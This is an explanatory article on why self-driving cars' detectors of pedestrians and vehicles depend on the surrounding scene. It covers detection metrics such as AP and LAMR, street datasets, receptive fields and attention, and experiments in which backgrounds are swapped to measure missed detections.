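# Why the recognition of vehicles and pedestrians by self-driving cars depends on the scene around them

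## What a road-object detector does and how its accuracy is measured

A self-driving car finds other road users largely by running camera images through a deep neural network, a program whose millions of numerical settings are learned from labelled examples. This network, called a *detector*, takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The training images come from real streets, where pedestrians mostly walk on pavements and cars mostly stand on asphalt. Ordinary training does not restrict the detector to the pixels of the person or car, so it can also learn to use the surroundings.

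*Context* means everything in the image other than the object itself. A detector shows *context dependence* if changing the context changes how it recognises an object whose own appearance stays the same. This is often useful, since a dark upright smudge is more likely to be a person on a pavement than in a treetop. It becomes *context bias* when it lowers accuracy for objects in unusual surroundings, such as a person on foot on a motorway. How much this matters on the road depends on what the car does with the detector's boxes, and most published accuracy figures only partly reflect that.

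### From the camera to the brakes

The first layers of a detector's neural network turn the pixels of a camera frame into features, grids of numbers that respond to edges and textures and, deeper in the network, to larger patterns such as legs or wheels. The detector uses these features to produce *detection candidates*, boxes that might each hold an object. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways of doing this. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, covers the image with template boxes of many sizes, shapes and positions. A first sub-network sorts these boxes into foreground and background, and the foreground boxes become candidates. A second stage collects the features that belong to each candidate, gives it a class and a score, and adjusts its edges. YOLO and SSD are one-stage detectors, which skip the separate step of proposing candidates and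 predict classes and positions directly from the feature grids.

Either way, the detector produces a long list of scored boxes, many of them wrong. Software deletes every box that scores below a fixed threshold, along with boxes that mostly overlap a higher-scoring one. If the woman's best box scores 0.48 and the threshold is 0.5, all her boxes are deleted and no later step takes her into account.

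The remaining boxes go to a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into a path for each road user and estimates where that path leads. A planner then uses the paths to decide whether to brake, steer or carry on. The camera used for the EuroCity images recorded 20 frames a second, and at that rate a tracker can usually fill in one missed detection in the middle of a path. But if the detector has missed the woman from the start, the tracker has no path to continue. Errors that stem from context are likely to persist across frames in this way, because the wall behind a pedestrian changes little from one frame to the next.

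If a detector misses a person, the car may drive on towards them, whereas a false alarm makes the car brake for nothing, which can lead to a rear-end collision and, if it happens often, put people off riding in the car. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Braun and colleagues note that about 90% correct detection is enough for driver-assistance systems, provided there are practically no false alarms. A human driver is there to catch the remaining tenth. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so a threshold that suits an assistance system may be far too high for it.

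A detector also has little time to find a pedestrian. With the camera used in *Pedestrian Detection* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2009), a person 1.8 metres tall who appears *h* pixels tall in the image is about 1800/*h* metres away. A car travelling at 55 km/h, or roughly 15 metres a second, would reach someone 80 pixels tall in 1.5 seconds and someone 30 pixels tall in 4 seconds. Dollár and colleagues concluded that a safety system has to detect people between those two heights, because at 80 pixels it may already be too late to warn a driver.

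### Overlap, precision, recall and the averages

Scoring begins with a rule for when a box counts as correct. Annotators draw a true box around each pedestrian, and the evaluation software compares it with the detector's box by *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. It falls quickly with small errors in position, so a box of the right size placed a third of its width too far left has an IoU of only 0.5. Pedestrian benchmarks usually accept anything above 0.5, a cut-off that Dollár and colleagues call arbitrary. KITTI, a German driving benchmark, requires 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, according to its official page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*.

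The software matches boxes to real objects one to one, highest score first. A matched box is a true positive (TP) and a leftover box a false positive (FP). A real object without a box is a false negative (FN), in other words a missed detection. Three ratios follow:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

miss rate = FN ÷ (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

All three depend on the threshold. *Average precision* (AP) removes this dependence. The software varies the threshold across its whole range, finds the highest precision the detector reaches at or above each of a fixed set of recall levels, and averages these values. KITTI has used forty recall levels since 2019 and used eleven before that.

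Work on pedestrians more often reports the *log-average miss rate* (LAMR), which sets the miss rate against the number of false positives per image. Dollár and colleagues prefer that pairing for cars, because a car can tolerate only so many false alarms per image whether the street is crowded or empty. Precision lacks this property: with the same number of false alarms, it rises simply because more pedestrians are there to find. To compute LAMR, the software reads off the miss rate at nine false-alarm rates *f*, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image, and takes the geometric mean:

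LAMR = exp( (1/9) × Σ ln(miss rate at *f*) )

Neither average measures a detector's recall at the threshold the car uses, and two detectors with the same AP can differ widely in recall. In an invented example, ten test images contain twenty pedestrians. Detector A finds twelve of them with no false alarms but misses the other eight at every threshold. Detector B's boxes, ranked from highest score to lowest, repeat the sequence false, correct, correct nine times, so it finds eighteen pedestrians and raises nine false alarms. A has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.6 and finds nothing beyond that, so its AP is 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. B can reach a precision of 2/3 at every recall level up to 0.9, so its AP is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60.

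| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall with at most one false alarm per image | 60% | 90% |
| Recall with at most one false alarm per ten images | 60% | 10% |
| LAMR (lower is better) | 40% | 67% |

Which detector is safer depends on how many false alarms the rest of the car can tolerate. A gets the better LAMR because five of the metric's nine reference points are at or below one false alarm per ten images. A team that could tolerate one false alarm per image but chose by LAMR would pick A, which misses eight people at that rate, over B, which misses two.

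Another limitation of AP is that it depends only on the order of the boxes by score, not on the scores themselves. If dusk halved every score that B produced, its AP would still be 0.60, but no box would score above a threshold of 0.5. An unusual background that lowers the scores of real pedestrians can therefore make the detector miss many of them at the threshold in use while barely changing its AP.

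The averages also depend on how much overlap is required between the predicted and true boxes. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) tested one Faster R-CNN on one set of street images and got a LAMR of 5.8% with a required IoU of 0.5, but 30.6% with 0.75. Most of the extra "misses" are people the detector did find, but with a loosely fitting box.

### The street datasets and the "reasonable" pedestrian

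Most accuracy figures in this field come from a handful of public image collections. One of them, Cityscapes, has a class label for every pixel but no boxes around pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues added the boxes and named the result CityPersons.

| Dataset | Recorded in | Size | Usual test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Los Angeles area | 250,000 labelled video frames, about 2,300 different pedestrians | at least 50 pixels tall, at most 35% hidden |
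| KITTI | one German city | 7,481 training and 7,518 test images | at least 25 pixels tall, at most "partly occluded" |
| CityPersons | 27 cities, mostly German | 5,000 images, about 35,000 people | at least 50 pixels tall, at most 35% hidden |
| EuroCity Persons | 31 cities in 12 countries | about 47,300 images, 238,200 people | over 40 pixels tall, under 40% hidden |

The four pedestrian datasets differ a good deal in what surrounds the pedestrians. CityPersons has about seven people per image and Caltech about one. More than 60% of Caltech's pedestrians are fully visible, compared with fewer than 30% in CityPersons. EuroCity Persons covers all four seasons and includes night-time images, while the other three contain only daylight and dry weather.

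The last column of the table matters most. Researchers call this group the "reasonable" subset on every dataset except KITTI, where the equivalent is called "moderate". Unless stated otherwise, a pedestrian-detection result nearly always refers to this subset. It leaves out people who are small in the image and people with a high *occlusion ratio*, the share of a person's full area that is hidden from the camera. The software treats them as "ignore" cases, so finding or missing them does not affect a detector's score.

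The 50-pixel floor alone excludes more than half of the annotated boxes, since Dollár and colleagues give a median height of 48 pixels in a longer 2011 study of the Caltech data. The Caltech-trained Faster R-CNN of Zhang and colleagues has a LAMR of 10.3% on the reasonable subset and 52.0% on people between 30 and 80 pixels tall. That height range is close to the one Dollár and colleagues considered essential for driving.

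Ranking detectors by their scores on the reasonable subset can even favor one that does much worse on partly hidden people. Braun and colleagues trained several versions of Faster R-CNN on the daytime EuroCity images. The version with the best LAMR on the reasonable subset, 7.3%, was trained without people more than 40% hidden, and its LAMR on people between 40% and 80% hidden was 52.0%. Adding such people to the training data worsened the LAMR on the reasonable subset to 8.1% but improved it on the hidden people to 33.9%.

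The height limit has some justification. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) calculates how far a car travels while its computer processes the image and its brakes take hold, and estimates that a person at that distance appears about 190 pixels tall in the Cityscapes camera. By that estimate, people under 50 pixels tall are still far enough away for the car to detect them in a later frame. The margin shrinks as speed increases. *Descriptor* (2026), a thermal-camera dataset paper, cites a US requirement that a car travelling at 100 km/h detect pedestrians at 50 metres or more. In the thermal datasets it examines, over 35% of the people are 29 pixels tall or less. The limit on occlusion has no comparable justification, because a person half hidden by a parked van may be three metres from the bumper.

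### Kinds of context, and what is not context

*Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, collects several definitions of context. Its own "local context" includes the appearance of the object itself, which is too broad for asking whether the surroundings change the result. For street scenes, four parts of context are worth separating. The background is the road, wall or hedge behind the object. Neighbouring objects include other cars, people, prams and bicycles. Layout is the object's place in the geometry of the scene: whether it stands on the ground, how far away it is, and whether its size fits that distance. Layout is unusually informative in driving because the camera is fixed to the car. In the Caltech images, for example, the centres of pedestrians fall in a narrow horizontal band across the middle of the frame.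 The fourth part is lighting, from low sun to street lamps.

Poor visibility of an object is a different problem from context dependence. A detector that ignored context completely would still miss a pedestrian more often when she was distant, blurred or hidden. The clean test for context dependence keeps her pixels fixed and changes only what lies around them. Many studies instead compare recall across natural scenes, where a pedestrian's appearance and surroundings change together. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors trained on CityPersons missed people with their legs together significantly more often than people in mid-stride. People who stand with their legs together are often waiting at crossings, so someone who compared recall at crossings with recall elsewhere could easily attribute the effect of pose to the crossing.

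The effect of occlusion is also hard to isolate. On KITTI, the detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones, but the occluded pedestrians were also farther away on average (16.9 metres against 13.2). A parked car that hides a pedestrian's legs is also a neighbouring object, so it changes both the context and the pedestrian's visibility. The effect of lighting is even harder to isolate, because darkness affects both the street and the person.

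The two causes also interact, because context can add most when the object itself provides little information. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) examined the pedestrians missed by Checkerboards, a strong detector from before deep networks became dominant. They had suspected that blur and poor contrast explained the misses among small people, but found that the cause was too few pixels. They proposed making better use of the surrounding image. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this remedy, since an add-on that supplied context had cut the miss rate of weaker detectors by about 5 percentage points but hardly changed that of Checkerboards. The CityPersons results were more favourable for small people. When the researchers gave Faster R-CNN an extra map that labelled each region of the street by type, LAMR fell from 25.6% to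 22.6% for people 50 to 75 pixels tall, with no gain for people over 100 pixels. Part of that improvement may come from the person's own pixels, which the map also labels.

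## How the surroundings enter the network's picture of an object

A detector receives the whole frame, and the numbers it uses to score a pedestrian's box depend on the pavement and any nearby wall or parked van as well as on the pedestrian. Convolution mixes information from the surroundings into those numbers, the box includes some background, and in many newer detectors a mechanism called attention adds information from anywhere in the image.

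### Receptive fields that outgrow the pedestrian

Most road-object detectors start with a convolutional network. Each layer slides a small window of learned weights, often 3×3 cells, across its input grid and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each sum is the value of one unit, and it depends only on a limited patch of the original image, called the unit's *receptive field*.

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a formula for the patch's width *r*. For each layer *l*, the formula uses the width *k* of the window and its stride *s*, the number of cells the window moves at each step.

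r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

A layer of stride 2 produces a grid half as fine as the one below it, so one cell in the new grid stands for twice as many pixels. In a stack of five 3×3 layers of stride 2, each layer widens the receptive field by two cells of the grid below:

| Layer | Pixels per cell in the grid below | Width added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 pixels |
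| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 pixels |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 pixels |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 pixels |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 63 pixels |

If a pedestrian is 40 pixels tall and 20 pixels wide, a unit centred on her in the third layer depends only on pixels inside her bounding box. In the fourth layer, a unit centred on her has a receptive field that extends past the box on the left and right. In the fifth layer, the box fills only 20% of the receptive field.

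Real networks have much larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues list sizes of 212 pixels for VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, 483 for ResNet-50, which many detectors use for their first layers, and over 3,000 for a large network from 2016. Cityscapes images are 2048 pixels wide and 1024 tall, so ResNet-50's receptive field is nearly half the image's height. Detectors often look for small objects on shallower, finer grids, where receptive fields are smaller. But the usual design, a feature pyramid, adds the deep features back into the shallow grids, which then also contain information from a wide area of the image.

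The receptive field is only an upper limit on the area that influences a unit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that the pixels within it count very unequally. A pixel at the centre can influence the unit along far more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge. Under simplifying assumptions, the influence in a stack of *n* stride-1 layers falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The curve's width grows with √*n*, while the full receptive field grows with *n*. Twenty 3×3 layers with equal weights have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the paper's formula gives a standard deviation of only 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along a row comes from the middle 15 pixels.

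The effective field still takes in much of the street, because strides widen it too. In the five-layer example, 80% of the receptive field's area lies outside the pedestrian's box, and with all weights equal, about 65% of the paths to the central unit begin there. Trained weights are not equal, so the share in a real detector could be higher or lower. Luo and colleagues found that effective fields tend to start small and grow during training.

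### What a box brings with it

Faster R-CNN uses region-of-interest pooling to turn candidate boxes of any size into feature grids of one fixed size, which its later layers require. According to *Pooling Methods in Deep Neural Networks, a Review* (2020), the software takes the feature map of the whole image, finds the part under the candidate box, divides that part into a fixed number of cells and keeps the highest value in each. The network therefore processes the image only once, however many candidates there are.

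A rectangular box around a pedestrian always includes some of the street, such as the areas beside her head and between her legs. A loosely fitting candidate box includes more. If it encloses her true box and has twice the area, its IoU with the true box is still 0.5, but at least half of it is background.

The features inside the box also carry information from outside it, because their receptive fields extend past its edges. *Learning Region Features for Object Detection* (2018) describes ordinary pooling as drawing on the box itself, which is true of the feature map but not of the image. It also notes that ordinary pooling gives identical features to two boxes less than 16 pixels apart, and 16 pixels is most of the width of the pedestrian in the example. In some later versions of pooling, the network learns where to sample the feature map and can in principle sample points anywhere in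 the image.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, tested how much information from the surroundings gets in this way by comparing three designs. R-CNN, the 2014 ancestor of Faster R-CNN, crops each candidate from the image before the network processes it, so nothing outside the box can affect the result. Faster R-CNN crops from the feature map, and YOLO does not crop at all. They built a tiny network of each design and trained it on artificial images, each a square of four small pictures of clothing and accessories. The network had to tell whether the top-left picture showed a pullover or a shirt, with the other three as context.

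| Context | Crop from image | Crop from feature map | No crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Random items | 87.9% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Items that usually go with the right answer | 87.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| Items that always go with the right answer | 87.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| The same training, but items swapped in the test | 87.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a score of 1.8% means that the network was classifying by the neighbours and hardly using the garment. The networks had only two convolution layers and two pooling layers. If the pooling windows were the usual 2×2 size, each unit's receptive field would be 10 pixels wide, and the crop from the feature map would take in only a thin strip of the neighbouring pictures, but this was enough to affect the classification. The last two rows are far more extreme than any street, because no street background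 appears with pedestrians every time. The third row, where the context was right 75% of the time, is a better guide. Its gain over a black background was only 1.2 points for the feature-map crop and 3.5 for the uncropped design.

Kayhan and van Gemert then tested full-sized detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object. When they blacked out the whole box around the object, R-CNN's accuracy fell to chance, about 1.3%. Faster R-CNN stayed well above chance, and YOLOv3 did better with the object blacked out than with the object visible on a black background. But the black rectangle still showed the object's size and proportions, which probably helps with something like a traffic light. The three detectors also differ in much more than where they crop. Accuracy peaked at 90.2% for Faster R-CNN and 87% for YOLOv3 when 100 pixels of background remained on each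 side of the object. It declined as the researchers restored more of the scene, so the useful context was mostly near the object, at least in these photographs.

Some detectors are designed to use distant context. *Inside-Outside Net* (2015) describes a detector with a separate network that sweeps across the feature map in four directions and summarises the image around each position. The detector joins these summaries to the features from inside each box before classifying its contents.

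### Attention across the image

Convolution spreads information outwards a few cells at a time, whereas *attention* connects two distant places in a single step. Attention is the main operation of transformers, the type of network behind many recent detectors. A transformer for images treats the picture as a list of small pieces called tokens and lets each token draw on all the others. *Unified Local and Global Attention Interaction Modeling for Vision Transformers* (2024) calls this a global receptive field.

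The same operation also works on candidate boxes. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026), in *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, added it to a Faster R-CNN. From the features rᵢ of box *i*, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that box *i* gives to box *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

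αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all boxes, so the weights for each box add up to 1. The network then adds a weighted mix of the values to the box's own features, with W a table of learned weights:

new rᵢ = rᵢ + W × Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

A faint box can therefore take on some of the features of two clear pedestrians, whether it is next to them or across the road. Another module combines the features, positions and sizes of the 32 or 64 highest-scoring boxes into one summary of the scene and passes it to every box.

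Giving a detector access to distant context does not necessarily make it more accurate. On BDD100K, a driving dataset with varied weather and light, AP rose from 31.0 to 33.0 overall and from 12.1 to 14.7 for small objects. On Cityscapes it fell from 36.4 to 35.5 overall and from 12.0 to 11.2 for small objects, although the paper's abstract reports substantial gains on small objects. The BDD100K table also lists a variant with a lower AP at a required IoU of 0.5 than at 0.75, which is impossible, so the gains need an independent check.

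### What the surroundings are worth as evidence

These mechanisms explain how context can reach a detector's decision. Why training makes use of it is easier to see in terms of probability. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, use a form of Bayes' rule that they take from earlier work on context:

P(O|F,B) = P(F|O,B) × P(O|B) ÷ P(F|B)

*O* is the object, such as a pedestrian at a certain spot, *F* represents the features of the object's pixels, and *B* represents the features of the background.

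- P(O|F,B) is the probability that a pedestrian is there, given everything in the image. A well-behaved confidence score would equal it.
- P(F|O,B) is the probability that a pedestrian in these surroundings would look like this. It depends on the background because, for example, a dark coat in front of a dark hedge leaves only faint edges.
- P(O|B) is the probability of a pedestrian at that spot judged from the surroundings alone. It is high for a pavement outside a school and very low for the fast lane of a motorway.
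- P(F|B) is the probability of such a patch in these surroundings, whatever it shows. Dark upright shapes are common along a row of trees, so one more of them is weaker evidence of a person. This term is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class comes out on top.

A neural network does not compute these terms one by one, and Son and colleagues note that nobody can make a convolutional network learn them in a set order. But training does push the network's scores towards the left-hand side. The usual training penalty for a wrong class is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The lowest average penalty a network could reach from the object's own features is H(O|F), the uncertainty about *O* that remains once *F* is known. With the background as well, it is H(O|F,B). The difference is what the background is worth:

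I(O;B|F) = H(O|F) − H(O|F,B)

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the background adds no information about the object beyond what the object's own pixels provide. On ordinary streets the background nearly always adds some, so a network that learns P(O|B) gets a lower penalty than one that doesn't. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the network found a pedestrian by her legs or by the kerb under her feet. The gain from using the background is tiny for a large, sharp pedestrian, whose own pixels are enough to identify her, but it can be considerable for one who is 30 pixels tall and blurred.

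The network learns P(O|B), the probability of an object given its background, from images of its training streets. If nobody in those images walks on a motorway, the best estimate it can learn for a pedestrian on a motorway is very low. That low estimate then counts against recognising a woman who climbs out of a broken-down car there, even though her pixels are as clear as any other pedestrian's.

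Son and colleagues suggest that a network learns to recognise roads before cars. Road pixels far outnumber car pixels in datasets such as Cityscapes, and a road is almost always in view. Roads also look more alike, since most are flat and grey, while cars vary in colour, shape and the direction they face. The network should therefore need fewer examples to learn the features of roads. It could then use the road to help it recognise cars, and fail to recognise them when the road looks different.

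This is a hypothesis. Son and colleagues removed road features from networks that had already finished training, so their experiments can show that car detection relies on the road, but not whether the network learned road features or car features first. There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. A detector's labels mark cars and pedestrians but not roads, so training rewards road features only as far as they help to find cars or reject false alarms. And a road that appears in every image can help to show where in an image a car is likely to be, but not whether the image contains one. A direct test would save copies of the network throughout training and check which copies contain road features and which contain car features.

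### From human vision to pedestrian detectors

The idea that surroundings help recognition came from research on people. *The role of context in object recognition* (Oliva and Torralba, 2007) reviews this work. In a 1975 experiment by Stephen Palmer, people who had looked at a kitchen counter then recognised a loaf of bread more accurately and a bass drum less accurately. Davenport and Potter later showed people scenes for 80 milliseconds and found that a fitting background helped them recognise the object, and a fitting object helped them recognise the background. Oliva and Torralba's own example is a blurred street scene in which viewers report a car and a pedestrian, although the two blobs are the same shape, with one rotated by 90 degrees.

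Hollingworth and Henderson argued that people perceive an object independently of the scene, and that a kitchen only makes them more willing to answer "bread" when they are unsure. Oliva and Torralba describe the question of whether context changes perception as open. The distinction matters less for a detector, because it misses a pedestrian whose score falls below the threshold whether the background changed the features it computed for her or only the final score.

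Antonio Torralba's *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (2003) turned the idea into a working computer vision method that predicts objects from statistics of the whole image, without first finding any of them. In this line of work, software filters the image for edges at eight orientations and four scales, then averages each filter's response within each cell of a 4×4 grid. It compresses the resulting 512 numbers to 80. From these, a trained model estimates which kinds of object are likely to be present, where in the image they would be and how large they would appear. Together, those estimates amount to P(O|B).

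Context helps a detector recognize objects that provide little information of their own. Jamali and colleagues list small, blurred, partly hidden and camouflaged objects as examples. They add that context also narrows the search, since a detector can skip places where the object is unlikely to be. A detector that ignored context would either miss more of these objects or raise more false alarms.

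Early attempts to add context to a pedestrian detector were disappointing. *Probabilistic Combination of Visual Context Based Attention and Object Detection* (Perko, Wojek and colleagues, 2008) tested two published methods on 1,572 street images from Darmstadt, Germany, with 4,133 labelled pedestrians. The underlying detector scored each image patch only by the pattern of its edges. One method estimated the horizon and kept the candidates whose size and position agreed with it. This lowered the detection rate, partly because the horizon estimate was badly wrong in about 10% of the images, where the method discarded most of the correct detections. The other method, which Perko and Leonardis had published a year earlier, multiplied each candidate's appearance score by a context score. When few false alarms were allowed, it did worse than the detector on its own.

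One cause was that both methods treated the detector's scores as probabilities, which they were not. In a version trained for different sizes of pedestrian, a top score was correct 89% of the time for people more than 128 pixels tall but only 59% of the time for those up to 63 pixels tall. Perko and colleagues therefore converted each score into *p*, the measured probability that such a detection is correct, and combined it with the context score *c*:

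combined score = p × (1 + (1 − p)²) × c

The middle factor is close to 2 for weak candidates and close to 1 for strong ones, so context can raise the score of a weak candidate in a likely place. With this change, the two methods raised the detection rate by about 4% and 7% on average. But *c* still multiplies the score of a strong candidate, so the formula can still give a low score to a clearly visible pedestrian in an unlikely place.

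Perko and colleagues also explain why the gains were so small. Most candidates in absurd places, such as the sky, already had low appearance scores, so adding context changed little. The false candidates that scored well often had a plausible size and position, so context could not rule them out. Context was a separate number in their system, which an engineer could adjust or remove, but a modern detector has no such number because its layers mix information about the pedestrian and the surroundings long before it computes a score.

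## What happens when only the background changes

A modern detector has no separate context score to inspect, so researchers measure the effect of the background by replacing it and checking whether the detector still finds the object. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues showed in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* that altering the background alone can suppress a detection.

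*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measures how often this happens with ordinary backgrounds by testing five detectors on edited versions of 4,952 COCO photographs. The detectors are Faster R-CNN, a two-stage design; YOLO26M, a one-stage design; and three transformers, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE. All five ran with their published weights, a score threshold of 0.25 and a required IoU of 0.5.

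Some edits moved, rotated, shrank or enlarged one object and kept the rest of the scene, and another neural network filled any gap this left. Other edits kept the objects and replaced everything else with either an artificial pattern or a picture from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene.

### Moving, turning and resizing an object

The table gives the range across the five detectors, counting only the edited objects. "AP kept" is the average AP over all strengths of an edit, divided by the AP on the original photographs.

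| Edit | Change in missed detections | AP kept |
|---|---|---|
| Turned | +62% to +147% | 51% to 62% |
| Shrunk | +41% to +168% | 77% to 83% |
| Enlarged | −12% to −5% | 102% to 106% |
| Moved | 0% to +41% | 89% to 102% |

Zlotnikov and colleagues count all four edits as changes of context because each alters how the object relates to its scene. But turning a car on its side also changes the car's appearance, and shrinking it removes detail, so neither edit isolates the effect of context. Accuracy for turned objects dropped sharply at 45 and 90 degrees but partly recovered at 180 degrees. An upside-down object is just as out of place, but its outline keeps its original height and width, which suggests that some of the drop at the other angles came from the change in the object's appearance.

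Only moving an object changes its context while keeping its appearance. In the 1,355 photographs with enough free space for a move, Faster R-CNN missed 41% more objects after the move, D-FINE 21% more, RF-DETR 12% more and Deformable DETR 9% more, while YOLO26M missed no more than before. Objects in COCO photographs appear almost anywhere in the frame, whereas pedestrians filmed by a car's camera appear within a narrow band. A detector trained on street images could therefore depend more on position than these five did.

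### A scale for how well an object suits a scene

For the tests with new photographs, Zlotnikov and colleagues wanted to know whether a strange background does more harm than a fitting one. They graded each pairing of object and scene by *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI), which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[ P(o,p) ÷ (P(o) × P(p)) ] ÷ −log₂ P(o,p)

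P(o) is the share of all images that contain object *o*, P(p) is the share that show scene type *p*, and P(o,p) is the share with both. If object and scene were unrelated, P(o,p) would equal P(o) × P(p), so the fraction would be 1 and its logarithm 0. Dividing by −log₂ P(o,p) keeps the result between −1, for pairs that never occur together, and +1, for pairs that always do.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs contain a bus, 50 show a bus station and 40 have both. By chance, 5 of the bus-station photographs would contain a bus, so the pairing is eight times as common as expected. The NPMI is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, which is 3, divided by −log₂ 0.04, which is 4.64, where 0.04 is the share of photographs with both. The result is 0.65. With 5 shared photographs it would be 0, and with 1 it would be −0.23. In the real data, pizza has an NPMI of +0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with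 the inside of a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

The counts came from YOLO-World, a detector that searches for any class named in words. It returned about 4.6 million detections of the 80 COCO classes in Places365. YOLO-World may itself detect a pizza more readily in a pizzeria, in which case the scale partly reflects the bias it is meant to help measure. When Zlotnikov and colleagues recomputed the scale using detections from each of the five tested detectors, the correlation with the original was between 0.68 and 0.78. NPMI also doesn't depend on where the object is placed in a scene, so a car pasted into the sky above a street counts as a good match.

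### Objects on other photographs

The main test used 1,079 photographs, each with one labelled object from 30 classes, including person, bicycle, car, bus and truck. Zlotnikov and colleagues cut out each object and pasted it onto 30 backgrounds from different parts of the NPMI scale. They used only backgrounds in which a detector had found no objects.

| Detector | Missed detections | False positives | All predictions | AP kept |
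|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% | 81% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% | 87% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% | 93% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% | 89% |

The percentage increases in missed detections are relative to each detector's own misses on the original photographs, so how much they matter for safety depends on how many objects the detector missed at first. If Faster R-CNN missed 10 of every 100 objects before the change, a 227% increase would bring that to about 33, and recall would fall from 90% to 67%. If it missed only 3, the same increase would bring that to about 10.

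AP barely reflects the rise in misses. YOLO26M kept 93% of its AP even though its misses rose by 159%, because its false alarms fell by about half and the gain in precision made up for much of the lost recall. Some of that gain probably comes from using backgrounds in which a detector had already found nothing, since these contain less that other detectors could mistake for an object. The 31% to 44% drop in predictions therefore overstates the loss of correct boxes.

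The size of the increase in misses depends heavily on how the backgrounds are chosen and averaged. The paper's formula averages over the length of the NPMI scale, so each stretch of the scale is weighted by its width, not by the number of images in it. In a related analysis with the same scale, the best-matched fifth of the pairings took up about 60% of its length. If the main test was similar, the 227% figure mostly describes objects in scenes that suit them, not objects that are badly out of place.

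Zlotnikov and colleagues also repeated the test with two other ways of grading backgrounds. When they used raw co-occurrence, misses rose by 19% for Faster R-CNN and 23% for RF-DETR but fell by 2% to 15% for the other three detectors. When they used the similarity in spelling between object and scene descriptions, which amounts to a random order, misses rose by 40% to 126%. The number of predictions fell by 32% or more in every case, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the effect holds however compatibility is defined. However, that conclusion is not true of missed detections for three of the five detectors.

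The increase was also smaller in photographs with several objects, at 24% to 72%. This may be partly because detectors already miss many objects in crowded photographs, so each further miss adds less in percentage terms. The other objects, which are also part of the context, stayed in the picture.

Tests on artificial backgrounds hint that detectors miss objects partly because background patterns compete with them, and not only because helpful context is lost. On plain colours, the change in misses ranged from a 3% drop for YOLO26M to a 43% rise for Faster R-CNN. On blurry noise, misses rose by 11% to 67%. Neither background offers helpful context, so losing that context would not by itself explain why noise did more harm.

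### Missing boxes and low scores

A detector can miss an object because it scores the object's box below the threshold or because it produces no usable box. Lowering the threshold can help only in the first case. To distinguish the two, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted an object as having a detection candidate if any box overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5 and scored at least 0.01. For objects with a candidate both before and after the background changed, they also compared the best scores. The table shows averages over the five detectors, for one object in each of the 4,952 photographs.

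| Match between object and new background | NPMI | Objects with a candidate | Score of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least compatible fifth | −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second fifth | −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle fifth | −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth fifth | −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Most compatible fifth | 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

If a detector found candidates for 100 objects on the original backgrounds, it would find them for only about 78 on the least compatible backgrounds, with scores almost as high as before. Lowering the score threshold to 0.01 recovered some of the lost objects, but a substantial gap remained. A car maker therefore could not solve the problem by accepting lower scores, even if the extra false alarms were acceptable.

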